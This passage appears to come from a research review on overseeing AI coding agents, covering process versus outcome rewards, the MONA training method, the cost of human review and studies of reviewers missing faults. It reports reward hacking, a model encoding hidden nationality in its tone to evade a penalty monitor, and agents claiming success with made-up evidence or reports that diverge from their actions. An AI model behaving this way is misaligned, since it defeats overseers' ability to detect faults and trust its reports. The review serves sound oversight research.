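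Finally, the agent devises its own plan. A reviewer may expect it to add an index, which helps a database find rows faster, and instead find it rewriting the join. No reference solution establishes which of these is the right next step, and two competent reviewers may judge the same edit differently.

### DeepSeek's objections and later attempts

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave three reasons for dropping the process reward models it had tried early in developing its reasoning model. First, fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because labels from models may not be good enough and labels from people don't scale. Third, using a model to supply the rewards leads to reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to get high scores in ways its developers did not intend. Retraining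 the reward model to keep up takes more computing and complicates the training process.

DeepSeek called reward hacking inevitable in this case, a strong claim for a short passage that reports no measurements. It also said that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable. It found process reward models good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but judged their benefit during large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. This is compatible with the OpenAI result because Lightman and colleagues tested ranking, not reinforcement learning.

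DeepSeek didn't need learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it trained on problems whose final answers a program could check. It did use them for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no such check existed. But it added the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage, after finding that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The report offers no alternative to step feedback for judging conduct that a check of the final answer would miss, which limits it as a case against such feedback.

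To address these difficulties, many researchers now generate the step labels by machine. Some train the judge to write out its reasons before giving a verdict, and *PRO-Step* extends this approach to retrieved evidence. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models usually failed on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. A judge that struggles with mathematics harder than it was trained on may also be unreliable when scoring a company's code.

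Reward hacking has also remained a concern. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes step-level supervision for GRPO, warns that a model trained directly on a process reward model's scores can exploit the reward model's systematic errors without reasoning any better.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses a program instead of a learned judge to check each step against a declared type signature, which states what kind of data an operation takes and returns. These checks need no human labels, and training can't make them less reliable, as it can a learned judge. But the faulty join would presumably pass such a check, because both joins return a table with the same columns and the new one just has fewer rows.

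### The safety case for judging steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who worked at the research organisation Ought, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) for building AI systems out of steps that people can understand and supervise. One reason was that the outcome of a long-range forecast or a policy decision may arrive too late to train on. The other was safety, since a system that optimises an outcome measure may find a strategy that scores well but that nobody understands.

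Uesato and colleagues extended the safety argument with the example of an assistant that interacts repeatedly with the same users. If training rewards total user satisfaction, the assistant can raise its reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Developers could penalise such nudging, but only when they detect it. If people instead score each action when it happens, the assistant might still change someone's preferences, but any higher ratings that followed would not count towards the score of the action that caused them, so training would not favour the action because of those ratings.

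This argument holds even if the person doesn't spot the manipulation, because training cannot reward an earlier action for a later gain. In mathematics, step feedback had instead usually meant more precise information about where a mistake lies. A developer can have that precision and still let later rewards reinforce earlier steps, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023) that the method may sacrifice too much capability. An agent can learn things from results that its supervisors don't know, but it loses that source of knowledge if it learns only from what they think of each step. Uesato and colleagues give computer-chip design as an example. Designers can score a layout by its power use and area and let an optimiser find a good one, but to give feedback on each placement, they would need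 detailed expert knowledge of why it is good.

If agents trained with feedback on each step are much less capable than agents trained on outcomes, developers under competitive pressure will probably train on outcomes anyway. In mathematics, OpenAI found a negative alignment tax, meaning that feedback on each step led to better performance than feedback on outcomes. This is weak evidence that the same would hold for agents, because people know how to solve competition problems and would usually recognise the correct step.

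### Rewarding a forecast

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) present a Google DeepMind method that turns the safety argument into a training procedure. They distinguish single-action reward hacking from multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are each necessary for the high reward.

For example, suppose the sample data in the pipeline run had included guest orders. At step 120, the agent deletes them from the sample. At step 137, it rewrites the join. The pipeline is too slow without the new join, but the new join is faulty and would have failed the tests if the agent had kept the guest orders.

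Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow:

value of step t = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

The rewards after step t are averages over what might happen, and developers often give later ones less weight. The successful tests at the end therefore make the deletion at step 120 more likely in future runs. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts off the later rewards and adds a forecast:

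value of step t = r(t) + a(t)

Here a(t) is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer gives it without looking at the action's later effects. Training then adjusts the model on each action using that action's own score. This optimises one step ahead, but the agent can still learn long plans as long as the overseer can see why each step is useful.

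At step 120, the overseer has to judge whether deleting records from the test data is a good way to make a pipeline faster. They don't need to foresee the join or suspect a scheme. If they see no benefit, they give the deletion a low score, which can't be raised when the tests later pass.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a corresponding result about incentives. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the current situation, reward and approval. Because approval is included, the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action being evaluated. For example, it might describe the deleted records as incomplete data that needed cleaning up.

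### Three tests of MONA

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, giving both methods the same rewards. Two of the settings used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had just two steps each.

In the programming setting, the model first wrote test cases for a problem, then code to pass them. A language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The code's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less reward and wrote better code. The model already wrote such good code that it had little left to learn, so the researchers had to prompt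 it to act as a bad programmer at the start. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

The loan setting tested hidden communication. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

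With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, and almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to signal nationality through its tone. For applicants with identical finances, it wrote that a Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English applicant had very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

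The researchers also accidentally ran a version that rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them. The model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, so the experiment is good evidence that later rewards can teach a model to hide information, but not that the penalty caused the hiding.

The third setting was a grid in which a program pushes blocks into a hole. The program earns 1 point for each block and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it detects the first block, but the program can push one block in front of the camera and then score with both. The second point offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra moves, so a program that plans far enough ahead will block the camera. With MONA, the program pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers let it plan over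 more moves, it became more likely to block the camera. They also added random errors to the overseer's forecasts. Even with large errors, some planning length gave good performance without cheating, though it sometimes had to be longer than MONA's single step.

These experiments support the mechanism, but they are very different from a 200-step coding run. The language-model settings had two steps each, and models or formulas gave the feedback instead of humans.

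### When the forecast uses results

An obvious way to save the overseer's time is to let the run finish and judge the result, but when Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting, the model cheated again. To score a rewritten application, they had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval. The model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the fixed copy towards the right decision for that nationality.

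MONA therefore conflicts with Zhang's definition of credit, which gives credit to a step that exploits a faulty final reward. Approval must be based on whether a step looks useful, even though this makes it a less accurate forecast of the score. The restriction also rules out several popular methods of scoring steps automatically, because they rely on finishing runs and checking the results.

In the strictest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them complete the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect that an intermediate option will often be better, in which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task. People can judge many plans that they couldn't devise or carry out. The overseer could also ask a research team or a prediction market to make this forecast. Each step away from the strictest version lets the agent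 use more strategies but also makes it easier for an exploit to earn approval.

### What MONA costs

Farquhar and colleagues accept much of Byrnes's objection. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by whether they looked useful would probably have given it a low score, making it hard or impossible to learn with MONA. In Go, failing to learn such a move has no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is faulty, a baffling action that scores well could be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer may have no way to tell which.

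MONA can still produce agents that outperform their overseers, because overseers only have to recognise a good action, not think of it. The researchers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems. They thought it would be useful for future systems that people can't reliably monitor, or where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

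It also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming setting, the model could have cheated in the second step alone by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. To prevent this, the researchers suggest making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. On a long task, smaller steps mean more forecasts, and a developer who trains a reward model to supply them has to worry about its errors again.

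The edit at step 137 of the original pipeline run earns a high reward without relying on earlier steps. An overseer asked for a forecast would probably approve it unless they checked the customer table.

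## How many hours of reading an agent's work would take

A person might take a few minutes to check the customer table before approving one edit. The time needed to judge every step that carefully depends on how many steps an agent's run has and how long a person spends on each.

### How long the runs are

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports an average of 28 steps per run on SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub issues, and 33 on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. The longest runs had about 200 steps. Larger tasks tend to produce longer runs. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested a coding model on DeepSWE, whose tasks ask for new features in existing software. The model's median run fell from 150 steps to 98 after further training, so a better agent may take fewer steps.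 In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a user gives the agent corrections as it works, one of the longest runs took over 1,000 steps, and the user made 332 tool calls to inspect the agent's work.

*Interlock* (2026) reports that, across 32,370 runs, the average run had 28 turns and 84,293 tokens, and one run in twenty had more than 171,000 tokens. These token counts cover the instructions, the agent's messages and saved reasoning, and the tool output. If a token is three-quarters of a word, the average run contains about 63,000 words. Someone reading at 240 words a minute, a plausible speed for prose, would need over four hours to read it once. Code and logs are slower to read than prose, although a reader can skip some of them.

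Some very large token counts for agents are a poor guide to reading time. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software projects that take agents hours, a model can take in hundreds of millions of tokens during one run. But the models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens across all runs. Most of the rest was repetition, because the program running the agent resends the history with every call, as Codex does. A reviewer needs to read that history only once. One run also contained 877 identical tool calls in a row, which a reviewer could skim.

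### Task length in human time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures length differently, by how long a skilled person would need for a task. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The exact values are uncertain. A correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

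A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that the agent works for 16 hours. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an example run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. SWE-Marathon gives agents up to 10 hours for projects that experts estimate would take people up to 400 hours. The number of steps is also a poor measure of the task, since repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty.

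The length of the record determines how much a reviewer has to read, and the time a person would need for the task gives a rough idea of how much the reviewer has to understand. An agent might finish in an hour what would take a skilled person two days, but the reviewer still has to understand all of that work.

### What annotators needed

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal et al., 2025) reports how long people took to label agent runs step by step. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging labeled 148 runs, some from SWE-bench and others from GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer by searching the web. They judged each span, which is one call to the model or to a tool, and recorded the type, evidence and impact of each error they found.

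A first pass at labeling took an average of 30 minutes for a GAIA run and 40 minutes for a SWE-bench run. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds, which raised the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes.

A first pass took between one and four minutes per span, depending on which span counts are used. The researchers reviewed samples of 33 GAIA runs with 697 spans and 30 SWE-bench runs with 444 spans, or about 21 and 15 spans per run. If those samples were typical, a first pass took 1.4 minutes per span on GAIA and 2.7 on SWE-bench, or 5.2 and 8.1 minutes including verification. Deshpande and colleagues give different averages for the whole dataset, 8 spans per run for GAIA and 33 for SWE-bench, which would make a first pass 3.6 and 1.2 minutes per span.

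This pace is probably too fast for finding silent defects. The annotators didn't check anything outside the record, and Deshpande and colleagues note that doing so would take longer. About 42% of the errors the annotators found were badly formatted output or failures to follow instructions, which are often visible in the record. They also can't have read everything, because the raw file for a SWE-bench run averaged over 600,000 tokens, far more than anyone can read in 40 minutes, though much of that was probably formatting and repeated text.

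A year later, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of runs in *Failure as a Process*. The set contained 1,794 runs of coding agents in a terminal, 1,184 of them failures, with more than 63,000 steps in total. At TRAIL's pace, a first pass would take one person 1,500 to 2,800 hours. Zhao and colleagues called manual annotation alone "prohibitively expensive", so they had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, draft the labels and cite its evidence. Two people then reviewed each complete run and settled the final labels. They still had to read the runs, though they didn't have to label them from scratch. Both started from the same draft, which may partly explain why they agreed so often.

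### The reading for one training run

Suppose a developer trains an agent on 64 tasks at a time, with 8 attempts at each task and 200 steps in each attempt. Then every update to the model uses

64 tasks × 8 attempts × 200 steps = 102,400 steps

At 1.4 to 2.7 minutes per step, a first pass through the steps in one training update would take about 2,400 to 4,600 hours. If training takes 300 updates, the reading would take between 730,000 and 1.4 million hours, or 400 to 770 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. PRM800K has enough labels for fewer than eight of these updates.

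The batch size, run length, amount of training and reviewing pace are all assumptions. One step usually includes both a model call and a tool call, which TRAIL counts as two spans, so the estimate could be too low by a factor of two. Later steps in a long run may also take longer to judge, because more has happened before them. But a reviewer who has read one attempt at a task already knows the code, so the next seven should be faster to read.

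The example's batch is larger than those in some published experiments. Mehta and colleagures and *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) both collected 128 attempts at a time, 8 at each of 16 tasks. *SWE-World* (2026) also used 128, 4 at each of 32 problems, and limited each attempt to 150 turns. But Wei and colleagues used up to 2,048 attempts per update, four times as many as in the example.

Mehta and colleagues collected 108 of these batches, or 13,824 attempts. If the attempts averaged 100 steps, reading them all once would take 33,000 to 62,000 hours. That is roughly a twentieth of the total in the example, but still 18 to 35 years of work for one person.

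The researchers didn't need anyone to read the attempts, because hidden tests and other automated checks determined the rewards. Each attempt's reward was the fraction of the requested checks it passed, or zero if it broke a protected test of existing behaviour. Experts had built the 1,700 tasks and their checks beforehand. This uses human time much more efficiently, since the same checks can score any number of attempts. The trained model improved on all six benchmarks they tried. But this is still an outcome reward, with the same blind spots.

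Money may not be the main obstacle to having people read an agent's work. Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators $12.66 per run, or about 60 to 86 cents per span. At that rate per span, a first pass for one update in the example would cost $61,000 to $88,000, and 300 updates would cost $18 million to $26 million. A leading AI company could afford this, although experts who understand the code would charge more.

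Speed is a harder problem. SWE-MiniSandbox runs its 128 attempts in parallel and limits each to five minutes of agent interaction. If each attempt took a person 40 minutes to read, as SWE-bench runs did in TRAIL, reading the batch would take 85 hours. More readers would shorten the wait, but even 1,000 people would need 2.4 to 4.6 hours for each update in the larger example. They couldn't start early, because the attempts for the next update come from a model that doesn't exist yet.

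### Ways to read less

People could read only a sample of the attempts. Reading one in a hundred, or about five of the 512 in each update, would take 24 to 46 hours per update. Over 300 updates, that is 7,300 to 13,800 hours, which a small team could manage. Christiano and colleagues relied on human feedback on a similarly small share of the agent's behavior in their Atari and robot experiments.

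A sample of this size will usually reveal common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If the agent does something wrong in 2% of its attempts, five attempts have only a 10% chance of including a case, but the 100 or so attempts sampled over 20 updates have an 87% chance. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would happen about 15 times over the whole training run, but the sample would have only a 14% chance of including one. These chances assume that the reader recognises the fault. The other 99% of attempts still need scores from a reward model, a judge model or the tests.

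A reviewer could instead read only the final code changes, known as the diff. The reference solutions for DeepSWE tasks add 668 lines on average. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading that many lines takes 1.7 hours, compared with 4.7 to 9 hours for a first pass through 200 steps. Reading only the diff would save more time on small tasks, because their diffs are shorter.

| What people read | Hours per update | Hours for 300 updates |
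|---|---|---|
| Every step, with TRAIL's verification | 8,900–13,800 | 2.7–4.2 million |
| Every step, first pass only | 2,400–4,600 | 730,000–1.4 million |
| Final diffs of 668 lines | 860 | 260,000 |
| Every step of one attempt in a hundred, first pass only | 24–46 | 7,300–13,800 |

The diff would include the faulty join, but it would leave out anything the agent did outside the code. In the 98-action run in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the two actions that mattered were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. A diff would show neither, but a list of the changes the agent made to outside systems would contain only those two entries. For actions like these, reading such a list could take far less time than reading the run.

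Software can also condense the record. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) turns logs that average 35,664 lines into graphs with about 35 nodes. It merges repeated actions, which would help a reviewer see that an agent had been looping. The reviewer would presumably still have to go back to the log to see that an edit had dropped the guest orders.

A reviewer might instead read only part of each run, but Zhao and colleagues' labels show why it is hard to choose which part. In failed runs, the error that decided the outcome came at step 7 in the median case, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong place. No error message appeared until step 23.

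A reviewer who reads only the beginning of a run has to judge steps before their consequences are visible. Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the opening parts of runs, without telling it how they ended, and asked whether each run was already past the point of recovery. The model caught 18% of the runs that were past that point when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the task's main requirements.

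A reviewer who reads only the end of a run can be misled, because in 26% of failed runs the agent claimed success with made-up evidence. Reading only the failed runs would also miss errors, since 71% of successful runs contained at least one error, which the agent went on to correct. These runs had passed their tests, so the labels can't be used to determine how many of them contained a defect that the tests missed.

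### The price of machine reading

A language model can read an agent's work far more cheaply than a person can. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a model answers the same questions about each step as a human annotator. The model labels a run in three to five seconds, at a fraction of a cent per call. The runs in the demonstration had only about six steps each. Even at one cent for every six steps, 102,400 steps would cost about $170. A first pass at TRAIL's rates would cost several hundred times as much. Steps late in a long run would cost more to label, because the model has to read more of the history to judge them.

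The saving is only useful if the model finds the errors. When Deshpande and colleagues gave language models whole runs from TRAIL, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for getting both the place and the type of an error right. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. Of the SWE-bench runs, 23% were too long for GPT-5.4 to process in one go. On the rest, only 7% of the places it marked as errors had also been marked by people.

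Judging one span at a time raised this to 86% with the same model. This large improvement suggests that how the model read was a bigger problem than its ability. But the measure only considers errors the model reported, so it doesn't show how many the model missed. The labels it uses as the answer key also came from people who had not looked outside the record.

Language models can also look for patterns across many runs. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, which borrows a method from the social sciences. The models describe what happens in each run, group the descriptions into categories, and continue with new runs until few new categories appear. Lu and colleagues applied it to more than 7,500 runs. On three benchmarks, its categories covered 74% to 91% of the failure types that human experts had identified and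 matched 58% to 88% of the experts' explanations of individual runs. Another language model decided what counted as a match. A developer could use AutoTraceGT to learn which recurring behaviors to look for, but it doesn't score each step.

### A company that doubled its output

Companies that use coding agents face a milder version of the same problem. Their developers submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues usually review before merging into the shared code. Reviewers generally read the changes, not the run that produced them.

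In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

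The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review spread from 19% of pull requests to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful reading and to have handled the extra work through approvals that needed less of it.

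When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The decline in review seems to come from the overall volume.

Other organisations show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use than for other pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Contributors the paper calls fleet operators had a much lower rate, about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before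 the analysis could detect any AI use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

Quality did not obviously fall when human review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and so did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. Much of the lost review may have been catching little, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer did. The data also can't rule out that more faults got through and nobody noticed.

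Merge and revert rates are weak evidence against that third possibility. If reviewers become more lenient, the merge rate can stay high whatever the quality of the code, and developers revert a change only once they know something is wrong. He and colleagues acknowledge that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out other problems. In data like theirs, the edit that lost the guest orders would count as a merged change that nobody reverted, at least until the finance team noticed the missing orders.

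## Why experienced programmers miss faults in work they have checked

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may read an agent's work, test it and approve something faulty. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often this happens by planting faults in a coding agent's output. Each of their 36 participants used the agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's first version was correct in two of the tasks and had a silent defect in another two. In the remaining two, it failed the automated checks, and a comment explained what was wrong.

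Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could move on, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing did not guarantee correct code.

### From checking to fixing

The researchers had usable results for 71 silent-defect cases. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%) and handed over faulty code in the other 43.

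The researchers traced what each participant did to find where the checking broke down. One function had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge would check a different requirement. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the fault, because the total should be zero. The participant would then have to notice that the total is wrong, correct the code and check the correction.

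| Stage reached | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) | All 71 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any check beyond the required one | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| A result that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Defect recognised | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Defect fixed by this route | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Defect fixed by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

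Almost all participants checked something. In six of the failures, the participant relied on the required check alone, and in 23 the participant added only generic checks. These 29 cases make up two-thirds of the failures. In five others, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In five more, they produced output that revealed the defect but did not realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

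Participants rarely knew when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on average, on the task where they caught it. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent fixing the defect, so it doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it.

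### Experience and a second attempt

More experienced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Participants who called themselves beginners in Python fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only seven people were in the advanced group, so the last figure is rough. How often participants used AI agents made no measurable difference.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. One participant explained that after failing a task they had felt sure of, they suspected "a trap in the questions". It is encouraging that people can improve this quickly, but some of the gain may come from practice with the setup, and reviewers at work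 rarely learn within the hour which of their approvals were mistakes.

The type of defect mattered at least as much as experience. Nine of 12 participants caught the missing refunds, but only one noticed that a timetable function merged back-to-back classes. Three caught the defect most like the faulty join, which was in a function that builds attendance lists. Once the function had listed a member for one class, it left that person out of every other class without an error message.

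### A better display of the agent's steps

Participants in these tasks had only one function to inspect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who had a record of an agent's steps. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Eight people took part in both of the first two.

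In the first study, participants worked with the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart contained only two.

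The second study tried three shorter summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written explanation with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written explanation and 65% with the checklist. Participants used each summary on different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the tasks were.

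For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each item to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

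When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one (g = −0.65). Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one (g = 0.18). But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85). These estimates are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence starts just above zero.

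Participants found errors faster with the new display, but the published averages also imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the old display.

### Reviewing code that someone else wrote

One reason experienced programmers miss faults is that they did not write the code they are checking. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Thirteen of them had at least seven years of programming experience, and most used agents daily. One said their understanding of code they had not written was very superficial, and described spending quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting.

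Corrections add to the work of reviewing. When a developer asks an agent to fix one problem, the agent may also change code elsewhere, so the developer feels obliged to review everything again.

When programmers review a colleague's code, the colleague usually remembers why they made a change. A reviewer can also ask an agent, but on a long run the agent may no longer have the early steps in its context window, so its answer could be a plausible reconstruction of its reasons.

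In the pipeline example, whoever wrote the old join probably chose it because some orders have no customer record. That person would have a good chance of spotting the problem. Anyone else would see the edit at step 137 as replacing one ordinary kind of join with another.

### Evidence scattered over the run

The information needed to recognise a fault may also be far from the fault. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a language model marked where the first consequential error entered each of 95 failed runs and where its effect became visible. In the median run, the error entered 18% of the way through. The median gap between the error and its visible effect was 67% of the run, which would be 134 steps in a run of 200.

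In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The labels behind these figures come from a model, and most of the runs were much shorter than 200 steps. The figures also describe only what agents overlooked, not what people would. But a human reviewer would have to make the same kind of connection between distant parts of the record, such as steps 46 and 137 of the pipeline run.

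Many reviewers never see either step, because they start from the agent's closing report. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned about 9% of the session's actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action in a session from the report alone, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

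A useful report has to leave out most actions, so the 9% is not a fault in itself, but a reader can't tell from the report whether anything important is missing. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. The researchers' automated method rated 35% of all claims as unsupported, but they drew no conclusion from that figure because the method agreed so poorly with their own reading of a sample. Reports from sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code were only 1.6 percentage points less complete, so an unusually incomplete report is weak evidence of a problem.

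### A reasonable process taken as proof

When participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and often it was. For example, the agent was right to look up the aquarium's prices, multiply them by the number of visits and compare the total with the cost of annual passes, but this method gives a wrong answer if the agent has guessed one of the prices. A flowchart shows the method clearly but can hide the guess, which may be why participants caught the fewest errors with it.

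On the checklist, the researchers marked a requirement as complete if the agent's record described it as complete, even when it was not. They suspect that the green check marks contributed to the misplaced confidence in the third study.

Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed similarly relied on the agent's plan, treating a good plan as a sign of good work and assuming that the agent had followed it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents skipped an average of 28% of the steps in their plans. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more the sequence of actions in its closing report resembled the plan rather than the log of what it did. A developer who compares the plan with the report may therefore find that they agree, even though the agent did something different.

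This comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading or writing files, so it gives little evidence of whether a report described a particular edit correctly. Departing from a plan is also often sensible, and in these sessions it did not make developers more likely to change the agent's code later.

Explanations written by a language model can also make faulty work more convincing. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition and raises an error if it is false. Participants judged whether assertions written by language models were right for the short functions they appeared in. Some assertions came with an explanation. On average, explanations did not help. Inaccurate or incomplete ones reduced the odds of a correct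 judgement by 42% compared with accurate ones. They also raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation.

The agent's note at step 137 would be an explanation of this kind. Its logic is valid, so a reviewer who checks only the reasoning will approve the edit. But its claim that every order has a customer is false, and the reviewer can't check that claim by reading the note more carefully.

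### Checks that pass either way

A check can expose a defect only if the defect changes the check's result. In the pipeline example, neither rerunning the tests nor running the pipeline on the sample data would expose the defect. If a reviewer asked the agent to look for mistakes, it might just repeat its assumption about customers. All of this would look like diligent checking, as did much of what Dissanayake and colleagues observed.

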